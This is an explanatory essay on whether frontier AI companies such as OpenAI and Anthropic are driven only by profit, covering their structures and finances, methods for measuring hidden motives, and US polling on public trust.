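# Do AI companies care only about profit? The evidence on motives in Silicon Valley

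## What the claim says and which companies it is about

A frontier AI company builds the most capable general AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known examples. People often call the group "Silicon Valley", although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

Many people believe that AI companies care only about profit. Others believe that most people who build AI care about safety and only a minority put profit first. Safety here means preventing serious harm from AI systems through misuse, accident or loss of human control.

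Neither view is easy to test as it stands. "They only care about profit" can mean at least three different things, and a minority could mean a minority of employees, bosses, decisions or companies.

### Three claims that people run together

Suppose a company has finished a new model, and its safety team asks for one more month of testing.

According to the profit-only view, AI companies care about safety only when it is profitable. If an extra month of safety work would neither cost a company money nor earn it any, its managers would have no reason to want it.

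A milder claim is that the companies value safety but put profit first when the two conflict. These managers would take the month if it were free, but would release the model now if waiting meant losing $500 million in sales. A conflict case is a decision like this one, where the safer option and the more profitable option differ. "Profit-first" means choosing the more profitable option in conflict cases, and can describe a person, a decision or a company.

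Another claim is that profit is one strong motive among several. Managers with mixed motives might accept the delay if it cost $500 million but refuse it if it cost $5 billion. They might also accept it for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but not for one that is only rude to customers.

Almost nobody in the industry denies that profit is a strong motive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a podcast interview that his company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" (reported in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). His remark is good evidence that money matters at Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the company cares only about money.

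Defenders of the companies make the opposite mistake when they conclude from the existence of a safety team that safety comes first. Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, described how Anthropic's emphasis on safety was helping it win business customers, and a company with no interest in safety for its own sake would pay for that too. We can tell the three claims apart only when safety costs a company money and brings none back.

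### The companies and the money

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 that subsidiary has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's whole board. At the time of the change, the foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. OpenAI wrote in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it wanted ordinary shares because investors putting in this much capital "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

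Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports, citing several former employees, that they did so mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) says this commitment could lead some investors to value the shares less. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 19, 2026, but a special class of shares keeps power with the seven founders.

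The other three are part of conventional corporations. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, is a division of Alphabet. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Alphabet and Meta are both publicly traded and can pay for AI with advertising revenue. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is now part of SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, which went public in June 2026.

Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money outside AI, so the clearest figures for AI as a business come from the other three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) compares OpenAI with Anthropic, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) covers SpaceX.

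| Company | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Operating result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion | Adjusted loss of $10.9 billion (margin of -109%) | Dina |
| Anthropic | $16.96 billion | Loss of $567 million (adjusted margin of +15%) | Dina |
| SpaceX, AI business | $7.6 billion | First operating profit since listing, for SpaceX as a whole | Gerut |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Anthropic counts all the sales it makes through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. SpaceX's figure covers much more than Grok. It includes rent for computing capacity, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google contributed to it. Headline losses can also mislead. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) explains that $72.4 billion of that was an accounting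 charge on notes that convert into shares. The company's operating loss over the same six months was $693 million.

Investors have put in even larger sums. Anthropic's listing raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic sold about $26 billion more in a private placement, and *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) lists Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia among the buyers. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, so it stands to gain when one of DeepMind's rivals does well. Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, then fell towards $1 trillion. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027 and is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue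 soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

In the profit-only view, profit has to mean expected financial gain, including a rise in the value of the shares. If it meant only this year's profit, the companies' losses would refute the view. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures relayed in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). But the owners of a loss-making company can still get very rich. Dario Amodei had a net worth of $15.5 billion in August 2026, according to Fore (2026), while Anthropic was still making operating losses. The losses therefore count neither for the profit-only view nor against it.

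### The two views at their strongest

Geoffrey Hinton is probably the best-known person to hold the profit view. He won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. "For the owners of the companies, what's driving the research is short-term profits," he told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*. The losses described above weaken the "short-term" part of his claim, but the broader claim that profit drives the research is harder to dismiss.

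The case rests on commercial pressure, not on anyone being unusually greedy. Investors have put tens of billions of dollars into these companies and want a return. A company that holds back a model for safety's sake risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Over time, safety work is most likely to survive if it attracts customers or staff, or keeps regulators away. Sincere people can work in such a company for years without changing what it does.

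The profit-only view arguably explains too much. Its defenders can explain a safety team as marketing, a safety pledge as lobbying and a refused contract as good publicity. If they can explain every sacrifice this way, no evidence could count against the view. Anyone who wants to test it has to say in advance what kind of act would count against it.

By contrast, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, said at the Nasdaq on the day of the listing that Anthropic was unlike other technology companies, largely because of its "safety-first" culture. The company argues that if a careful company can build AI safely and also succeed commercially, its rivals will have to compete on safety too, which it calls a "race to the top". Revenue is then a means of making the industry safer. People who worry about AI join the company because they expect others to build the technology anyway,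 and they think a leading company has more influence over how that goes than an outside critic.

This argument has a similar problem, because if staying at the front makes everyone safer, then almost any profitable decision counts as a safety decision, and no choice would show that the company had put profit first. Daniela Amodei was also speaking only for one company, on a day when it had shares to sell. OpenAI makes a comparable claim for its own structure, under which mission and commercial success are supposed to "advance together", but neither company's description of itself establishes its motives.

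Good motives would not make a company safe, either. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". That judgement is about consequences, and it could be true even if the people at Anthropic are sincere about safety.

### A minority of what?

Hinton was talking about owners. He said that researchers follow their curiosity, so his answer depends on whose motives are in question.

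For staff, the share is the proportion of employees who put profit first. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. Most of its early recruits came from the AI safety community, but three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the company's interviewers now ask job candidates about putting the mission ahead of the future share price and that, according to a source, Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. If he is right to worry, the profit-first share of staff could rise every year while the founders' motives stay the same.

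AI companies have far fewer leaders than employees, and each leader has more influence over what the company does. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company that he had helped launch it as a nonprofit and had agreed with its promise to work for humanity, free from the need to make financial returns. According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*, he also acknowledged that his stake may now be worth more than $20 billion, perhaps closer to $30 billion. The stake shows how much he could gain, but neither it nor a survey of OpenAI's staff would show why he acts as he does.

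Decisions need to be counted separately. Anthropic wanted to restrict how the Pentagon could use its models, including for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. Rivals then agreed to the "all lawful use" terms that Anthropic had rejected. This single dispute counts as several decisions, one for each company, regardless of how many people worked there.

There are only five companies, so reclassifying one changes the share that is profit-first by 20 percentage points. The share therefore depends heavily on the rule for calling a whole company profit-first.

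The profit-first share of a company can differ widely depending on whether we count staff, leaders or decisions. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 100 of whom are profit-first, and six of those 100 sit on its ten-person leadership team. In one year, the company faces 20 conflict cases and takes the more profitable option in 15. The profit-first share is then 10% of staff, 60% of leaders and 75% of decisions. If a profit-first company is one that chooses profit in more than half of its conflict cases, this company qualifies. An employee could correctly say that only a small minority of colleagues put profit first, and an outsider could correctly say that the company usually does.

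### Motives that are neither profit nor safety

Proof that a researcher or founder isn't motivated by money doesn't show that they are motivated by safety. People who build AI have many other motives, several of which push them to build it faster.

Hinton singled out curiosity. He said researchers start from questions such as how to make a computer recognise things in images, not from the future of humanity. According to Axios, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries. That aim is generous, but wanting cures soon also gives a person a reason to work quickly.

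Musk and Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, founded the company in large part because they wanted to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, before Google did. Musk was preoccupied with the possibility that Hassabis and Google would dominate the technology. It's hard to say whether this came from worry about safety, rivalry, or both.

Fear of being left behind is a motive closely related to profit. Dario Amodei has said that if Anthropic stays on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company". A profit-first manager would share this fear because a defunct company earns nothing, but so would a manager who wanted the company to survive for the sake of its mission. An outsider might see both make identical decisions.

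Some critics think the main aim is power, which a person could want while caring little about profit. On the eve of Anthropic's listing, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, which is a charge about money, but also of trying to "amass power in the name of the greater good". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), which announced the statement, also alleges an attempt to consolidate power.

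Status is harder to identify as a motive, since few people admit to seeking it. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, came close to accusing other AI bosses of it when he said that those who issue apocalyptic warnings have "a god complex". Axios presumed that he meant Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Nvidia still bought shares in Anthropic later.

National rivalry matters too. Some executives argue that American companies must build powerful AI before Chinese ones do. Google has agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful government purpose, and an executive could support such a deal for revenue, patriotism, or both.

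This limits what giving up money can prove. A researcher who turns down a higher salary to work on the largest model in the world has shown that money is not what he wants most, but his salary doesn't indicate whether he would vote to delay that model.

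## How a share of profit-driven people or decisions could be measured

To measure how often a company puts profit first, a researcher has to divide the number of decisions that favored profit by the number in which the company could have chosen either profit or another goal. Both numbers are hard to get because companies make most decisions in private and people have reasons to misdescribe their motives, even to themselves. But a partial record can still set limits on the answer, and economists and survey researchers have methods for estimating things that people hide.

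### Which decisions count as evidence

Most decisions that make AI safer, like having a safety team, could also protect a company's brand, win customers or avert regulation. Companies would be expected to make these decisions whether they care only about profit or about other things too, so the decisions don't show which is true.

Intelligence analysts often have to work with evidence that fits several hypotheses, and Heuer (1999) gave CIA analysts a procedure for dealing with it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he compares such evidence to a fever, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. He advises analysts to look for evidence that would disprove a hypothesis, because they can nearly always find plenty that fits it.

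For AI companies, that evidence has to come from cases where profit conflicts with other goals. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit how Anthropic makes money from its most capable models.

Whether a decision is a conflict case depends on what the managers expected when they made it. Suppose a company refuses a $200 million contract on safety grounds and then gains $1 billion in sales from customers who admire the refusal. The managers chose safety over profit only if they didn't foresee those sales. If they did, refusing was the profitable option and there was no conflict. The accounts would be the same either way, so a researcher needs forecasts, emails or board papers from before the decision.

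People can also disagree about which option was safer. A manager who believes in the "race to the top" may think an early release makes the whole industry safer, while the company's own testers think the opposite. Researchers therefore need to set a rule before looking at the cases, such as "the safer option is the one the safety team recommended", to avoid picking the definition that gives the answer they expect.

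When safety and profit conflict, a company that cares only about profit and one that values safety but puts profit first would both choose profit, so these decisions can't show which kind of company made them. Only a decision with no money at stake either way could show the difference, and such decisions are rare.

### What a partial record can prove

A hypothetical company makes 200 decisions about its AI models in a year, 50 of which are conflict cases. Outsiders can judge only 30 of the 50, because they don't know what happened in the other 20. They find that the company took the more profitable option in 18 of the 30.

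The company put profit first in 18 of 50 conflict cases (36%) if it chose safety in all 20 hidden cases, and in 38 of 50 (76%) if it chose profit in all 20. Given what outsiders have observed, the profit-first share must lie between 36% and 76%.

Profit won in 18 of the 30 visible cases, or 60%. That would be a reasonable estimate of the overall share, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, if the 30 had been picked at random. But cases usually become visible because somebody wanted them to. A company will announce a contract it turned down for safety reasons, and a former employee will tell a reporter about a test that managers cut short. The visible cases could therefore make the company look better or worse than it is.

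Outsiders can't tell from this record whether profit-first decisions are a minority, because 20 of the 50 cases are hidden. They could prove a minority only if the company had chosen profit in four or fewer of the 30 visible cases, and a majority only if it had chosen profit in 26 or more. Each hidden case that comes to light narrows the range of possible shares by two percentage points.

The range is much wider for all 200 decisions. Profit may have driven all of the other 150, if the managers approved safety work only when they thought it would pay, or it may have driven none of them. The record is therefore consistent with a profit-first share as low as 9% (18 of 200) or as high as 94% (188 of 200).

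These counts also give every decision equal weight. If a company put safety first in 49 small decisions and profit first when deciding whether to sell a dangerous model, its profit-first share would be 2%.

### How much one act should change a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far new evidence should change a belief. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that a company gives safety real weight, which is odds of 1 to 3. When the company does something, this person estimates how likely a company that gives safety real weight would be to do it, and how likely a company that doesn't would be. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the number by which to multiply the odds.

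Suppose the company publishes a safety policy. Publishing one takes little effort, so perhaps 90% of companies that give safety real weight would do it, and 60% of those that don't. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds that the company gives safety real weight to 1.5 to 3, a probability of 33%. The full calculation is (0.25 × 0.9) ÷ (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.6) = 0.33.

Now suppose the company holds back its best model for six months and loses billions of dollars in sales. Perhaps only half of the companies that care would go that far, and 5% of the others. The ratio is 10, so the odds become 10 to 3 and the probability rises to 77%. An act is a costly signal when someone without the motive would be unlikely to do it.

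The same numbers show what to conclude when a company has the chance to do something and doesn't.

| Invented act | Belief if the company does it | Belief if it could have but didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap (0.9 against 0.6) | 33% | 8% |
| Costly (0.5 against 0.05) | 77% | 15% |

Doing something that costs little money is weak evidence that a company cares about more than profit, but failing to do it is fairly strong evidence that the company doesn't, because nearly every company that cared would have done it. Repeating such acts adds little evidence. A company that has published one safety report will probably publish the next whatever its motives are, so ten reports are only slightly better evidence than one.

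Most arguments are about the 5%, the chance that a company interested only in money would have made the same sacrifice. A cynic might put it at 40%, because of the publicity. The sacrifice would then raise the probability that the company has other motives from 25% to just 29%. People who disagree about why Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms may agree on every fact of the dispute and differ only on this number.

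CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if they back down or break their promise. It describes four ways of sending one and applies them to AI:

- tying hands, such as making a public commitment to test models
- sunk costs, such as paying for testing facilities at the start
- instalment costs, such as agreeing to continuing checks that will cost money later
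- reducible costs, such as investing in models that are easier to interpret, where the sender pays at the start but may offset the cost over time

Reducible costs are the weakest evidence of a motive other than profit, because a company may expect to recover the money. A public promise is evidence of such a motive only to the extent that the company would be penalized for breaking it. CSET also warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments.

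Companies usually give up little by making a statement, and they adapt what they say to the audience. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, examined the filing for Anthropic's public share offering and concluded that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company has reason to sound commercial to investors and careful to the public, whatever it really wants, so a statement is better evidence of its motives when it is likely to annoy the people it addresses.

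### Asking people about motives they may hide

The obvious way to measure the share of profit-driven staff is a survey. A researcher could ask employees whether they would support releasing a model that the safety team thought unready if it made their stock more valuable. But people often lie about things they aren't proud of. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) collects studies that compared people's answers with records of what they had done. In a study of businesses in Uganda, 85% of those that evaded tax denied it.

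People may distort their survey answers because they fear material consequences, fear what others will think, or want to think well of themselves. An employee of an AI company could have all three reasons. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that people distort an answer only when they have in mind someone who might learn it, who prefers a particular answer, and who could impose consequences for a different one. That person may be an employer or even the respondent.

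The preferred answer may differ between companies. An employee might hide an interest in money at a company that asks job candidates whether they would put its mission ahead of the share price, or hide safety concerns at one whose managers find such warnings tiresome. If a survey then found more profit-first staff at the second company, part of the difference might only reflect what employees at each are embarrassed to admit.

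A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without asking any of them to admit it. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups and gives both the same list of harmless items, with a sensitive item added for one group. People report only how many items apply to them. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* describes an American study from 1997 that asked how many things on a list upset people, such as higher petrol taxes and million-dollar contracts for athletes. One group's list also included a black family moving in next door. That group reported 2.37 items on average, and the other group 1.95. The difference of 0.42 implies that the extra item upset 42% of people.

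In an AI company, the harmless items might be "I have worked at a university" and "I often work at weekends", and the sensitive item might be "I would support an unsafe release if it made me rich". The method doesn't always hide a person's answer, because someone who says that every item applies has admitted to the sensitive one.

The bigger problem is that a list experiment needs many more people, because only half of the respondents see the sensitive item and the harmless ones add noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that a typical list experiment is about 14 times as variable as a direct question, so it would take 28,000 people to match the precision of asking 2,000 directly. Even if 2,000 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees took part, the margin of error would be about plus or minus eight percentage points.

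A direct question can therefore be the better choice even when some people lie. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* reports that a list experiment with 2,000 respondents comes closer to the truth only if lying would shift the direct result by more than 3.9 points. With 1,000 respondents, the threshold is 5.6 points. Blair and colleagues found that the shift was typically smaller than 10 points across 30 years of list experiments. But they compared two sets of survey answers rather than checking answers against records, so they could have missed lies that people told in both.

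It is also unclear whether list experiments work at all. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that checked them against the truth about each respondent, and direct questions were more accurate in both. In the Ugandan tax study, about 18% of admissions from the list method were false, compared with 5% of those from direct questions, apparently because the list task confused people.

Randomised response instead protects people by letting chance decide some of their answers. Each respondent privately rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question. Anyone who rolls a 1 must say yes, anyone who rolls a 6 must say no, and everyone else tells the truth. The researcher never learns what anyone rolled. EGAP describes a study in Nigeria that used this method, with the 1 and the 6 swapped, to ask people whether they had known any militants.

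Suppose 600 AI employees answer the question about an unsafe release this way, and 180 of them, or 30%, say yes. About 100 will have said yes because they rolled a 1, and another 100 will have said no because they rolled a 6. The other 400 told the truth, and 80 of them said yes, so the true share is 20%. As a formula, the share is (0.30 − 1/6) ÷ (4/6) = 0.20.

This works only if people follow the rule for their roll. If 30 of the 100 who rolled a 1 are too reluctant to say yes, the researcher counts 150 yes answers and calculates a share of 12.5%. Such reluctance is plausible. In one set of experiments that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, more than 79% of respondents said they fully understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them anonymous. Studies that checked randomised response against known facts got very uneven results, and some produced negative estimates.

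A careful survey of AI staff would probably ask a direct question anonymously online and also test one of these methods on part of the sample. A large difference between the two results would be a reason to distrust both.

### Estimating the cases that nobody has found

Surveys can't fill in the 20 hidden decisions in the invented company. Economists who study corporate fraud face a similar gap, because they know how many companies the authorities have caught but not how many have cheated.

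Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found a way to estimate how many corporate frauds go undetected. Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest audit firms in the United States, collapsed after the 2001 accounting scandal at its client Enron. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the books thoroughly. Journalists and investors were also suspicious of these companies. The economists counted frauds that began before the scandal and came to light in the two years after it, and compared 353 former Andersen clients with about 2,400 other large companies.

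In University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, Dyck explains that researchers found about three times as much fraud among former Andersen clients as among other companies. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, and the extra scrutiny they received exposed all their frauds, then normal scrutiny exposes only one fraud in three. Dividing the share of companies caught in a normal year (3.4%) by this detection rate (about 0.33) gives a true share of about 10%.

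The assumption of equal honesty is easier to defend. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients did no worse than other companies on eight measures of fraud and manipulation, and a few years later, when the scrutiny had faded, the difference in detected fraud disappeared. Scrutiny probably didn't expose all fraud, so the 10% is best read as a lower bound. The economists also had no proof of intent, because the companies settled the cases before any verdict, so they measured the companies' conduct without establishing their motives.

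A similar natural experiment for AI companies would need an event that opened up the records of some decisions but not others, for reasons unrelated to how the company had behaved. The event would also have to be a surprise, so that nobody could behave better in advance. Ideally, the decisions would be chosen by lottery. For example, a regulator could pick 100 past release decisions at random and read every email about them. If the regulator found that companies had put profit ahead of safety in 18% of these decisions, while journalists had found this in only 6% of the rest, then journalists normally find about a third of such cases.

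In practice, AI companies' files become public through lawsuits, which are less useful because plaintiffs choose whom to sue and lawyers choose which documents to show the court. A leak from a law firm or software supplier that served several AI companies would be closer to the Andersen case, as long as the leaker hadn't picked out the worst documents. With only five leading companies, the comparison would have to be between decisions rather than companies.

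Employees are the other likely source. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported fraud cases in large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees, the media and industry regulators were important in exposing the fraud, while investors, auditors and the financial regulator did less than one might expect. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could expect a monetary reward. Employees of AI companies have access to information, but many also own shares that would lose value in a scandal, so their silence is weak evidence that there is nothing to report.

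### Honest answers can still be wrong

List experiments and randomised response can hide an answer from the researcher, but the person giving it still knows what it is. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that neither method can correct for people who are protecting their image of themselves. Such people may look selectively at the evidence or persuade themselves that others behave worse.

An engineer with $3 million in shares might read two reports on a planned release, one reassuring and one alarming, and search only the alarming one for mistakes. After finding a few, she could sincerely believe that the release is safe and say so even in an anonymous survey. The money would have affected her judgement without her noticing. But an outsider can't assume this about everyone who thinks a release is safe, because some releases are safe.

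A researcher could look for the effect across a group, even if it can't be identified in any one person. For example, she could show all the staff the same release plan and tell a random half that it came from a rival. If they judged the rival's plan much more harshly, loyalty or money would be a likely explanation, although some might simply trust their own company's engineers more. She could also ask people about their colleagues, since they may easily see a motive in others that they can't see in themselves, but Bursztyn and colleagues found too little evidence to say how well such questions work.

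Mixed motives are a different problem. Suppose a manager approves a release both because it will make money and because she believes it will help patients. If either reason alone would have been enough, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of her decision was due to profit.

Asking how much money people would give up for another goal describes mixed motives much better than labelling them profit-driven or not. EGAP describes conjoint experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between two options whose features vary at random. In one experiment, respondents chose between pairs of imaginary immigrants who differed in education, occupation, country of origin and six other ways, and the researchers calculated how much each feature mattered. AI staff could choose between release plans that differ in revenue, delay and risk. The results would show how much revenue most of them would give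 up to halve a given risk.

People may choose differently in a survey than they would with their own money at stake. EGAP cites research in Brazil in which information about corruption affected support for politicians very differently in a survey than in a real setting. Decisions are easier to classify than people, because a researcher who knows what the options were and what the managers expected from each can record which one they chose without determining why.

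### What would count for and against each view

Heuer told analysts to write down in advance which future observations would suggest that they were wrong. For the two views of AI companies, such a list might look like this:

- For the profit-only view: companies take the more profitable option in nearly every conflict case, even when the safer one would cost them little, and safety teams lose their budgets whenever their work delays a release.
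- Against the profit-only view: a company gives up a large sum for safety, its private forecasts from the time show that it expected no later gain, and it makes no effort to publicise the decision.
- For the view that only a minority put profit first: most staff give up substantial money of their own when it conflicts with safety, and profit wins in fewer than half of conflict cases even if every hidden case counts as a win for profit.
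- Against the view that only a minority put profit first: most staff say in a well-protected survey that they would accept an unsafe release for money, or records opened at random show that profit won in most conflict cases. The survey would count against it as a claim about staff, and the records as a claim about decisions.

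## What the public believes about company motives, and how accurate such beliefs are

Most Americans tell pollsters that they distrust AI companies. But people can distrust a company because they think it is greedy, reckless or incompetent, so polls about motives are more useful here than polls about trust, although there are fewer of them.

### Which motives people see

In May 2026, CBS News and the polling company YouGov asked 2,064 American adults whether AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI for each of four purposes. In the poll, 78% said the companies wanted to give themselves more power, and 78% said they wanted to replace human workers (CBS News, 2026). Majorities also said the companies wanted to make scientific and medical advances (71%) or to make tasks easier for people (68%).

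People answered yes or no to each purpose separately, so they could see several motives in the same companies. Since 78% said yes to power and 71% to scientific advances, at least 49% must have said yes to both. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see scientific aims (79% against 70%) and less likely to see a wish for power (75% against 83%), but large majorities in both parties saw each motive. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) interpreted the results as showing that people see "a range of reasons".

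The poll's options did not include making money or preventing harm, so it doesn't measure how many people hold the profit-only view. Someone who holds it could have said yes to all four purposes, since a company can make money from software that replaces workers, finds new drugs or saves people time. The question also covered only why companies promote AI, not what they would do if safety reduced their sales.

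A month later, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 43% said the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, by favouring established firms and blocking competition. Another 9% said they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% said both motives were equally strong, and 33% were unsure.

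The two polls are fairly consistent. Most people name both a generous and a selfish motive if they can name several, but people asked to pick the main motive choose self-interest over public protection by nearly five to one. However, Verasight asked only about lobbying, and people may expect more self-interest there than in a decision about whether a model is safe to release.

Adults under 30 were the most suspicious age group in the Verasight survey, with 53% thinking the proposals mainly served the companies, compared with 39% of those aged 65 and over. But older people were more often unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, the figures were 71% and 64%, so about half of the gap exists because young people were more likely to give an opinion.

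Some people bring up profit unprompted. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) asked 1,087 adults whether they had strong feelings about any of six companies working in AI, and recorded their spoken answers. Most didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. Those with opinions talked about ethical conduct, privacy and surveillance, and whether companies put profit before the public good.

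YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask Americans about AI, and 32% of respondents talked about corporate responsibility, mostly negatively. One said of the companies, "I do not trust them to make decisions not influenced by profits." The claim that profits influence companies' decisions is much weaker than the claim that companies care only about profit.

### How far people trust the companies

Polls about trust give a clearer picture, although the results depend on the wording. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February, found that about six in ten weren't confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The share was 65% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans, whereas two years earlier the parties hadn't differed meaningfully.

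Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%.

Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, and Pew's is nearly as broad. Someone answering Gallup's question might be thinking of a bank's chatbot or an employer's hiring software rather than OpenAI or Anthropic.

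Four other polls were specifically about AI companies. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out the same month. *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the advocacy group Demand Progress, reports results from 2,257 likely voters. Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 people in late 2025.

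| Source | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Business Times | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worried that they haven't |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some, 74% little or none |
| Demand Progress | Trust in companies developing AI "to adequately prioritize safety" | 12% trust, 70% distrust, 19% not sure |
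| Anthropic | Trust in AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% trust |

The Demand Progress question comes closest to measuring whether the public thinks AI companies put profit ahead of safety, because it is about the companies' priorities. Majorities of Democrats (78%) and Republicans (58%) distrusted the companies. The advocacy group also asked about lobbying and about a bill to stop states from regulating AI, but those topics probably didn't influence the answers because the trust question came first. However, the question's wording doesn't include what the companies put ahead of safety, so people who answered "distrust" might have been thinking of profit, power, a race with China or overconfidence.

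AI companies came last among the institutions in Anthropic's survey, behind the federal government (20%) and far behind independent experts (43%). Anthropic published this result even though it had an interest in a more flattering one. The survey also asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, and 44% of people put prioritising safety over growth among their top three answers. That question measured what people want from the companies, rather than what they think the companies do now.

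Many of the people who gave these answers know little about the companies' leaders. Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), another advocacy group's survey of 1,800 registered voters, found that 44% had no opinion of Sam Altman, compared with only 18% for Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta. Yet about 98% of the people in the Quinnipiac poll said how much they trusted "the leaders of AI companies". The two polls were nine months apart, and Altman may have become better known in between. Still, many people probably judged the leaders as a group rather than individually.

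### What people assume about companies in general

People who know little about a company can judge it by their beliefs about companies in general, which psychologists have found tend to be unfavourable. Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron (2017), in *Anti-Profit Beliefs*, ran seven studies and concluded that Americans believe profit necessarily conflicts with the good of society.

*We have an ingrained anti-profit bias* (Jarrett, 2017) describes several experiments on public attitudes to profit. In one, participants rated large American companies for profitability and for bad practices, such as operating at other people's expense. The more profitable they thought a company was, the worse they thought it behaved, while experts' assessments of the same companies showed the opposite pattern. In another, participants read identical descriptions of organisations labelled either for-profit or not-for-profit,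 and expected the for-profit ones to do more harm and less good.

This second result suggests that OpenAI would have lost some public goodwill by adding a for-profit subsidiary even if it had changed nothing else about how it worked.

The researchers weakened the bias by asking people to think about how a company must treat its staff well, improve its products and protect its reputation to stay profitable for many years. When they instead asked people to assume that customers had few choices and knew nothing about companies' reputations, the answers were the same as with no prompt. People seem to picture such a market by default. The bias generally held regardless of political leaning or knowledge of economics.

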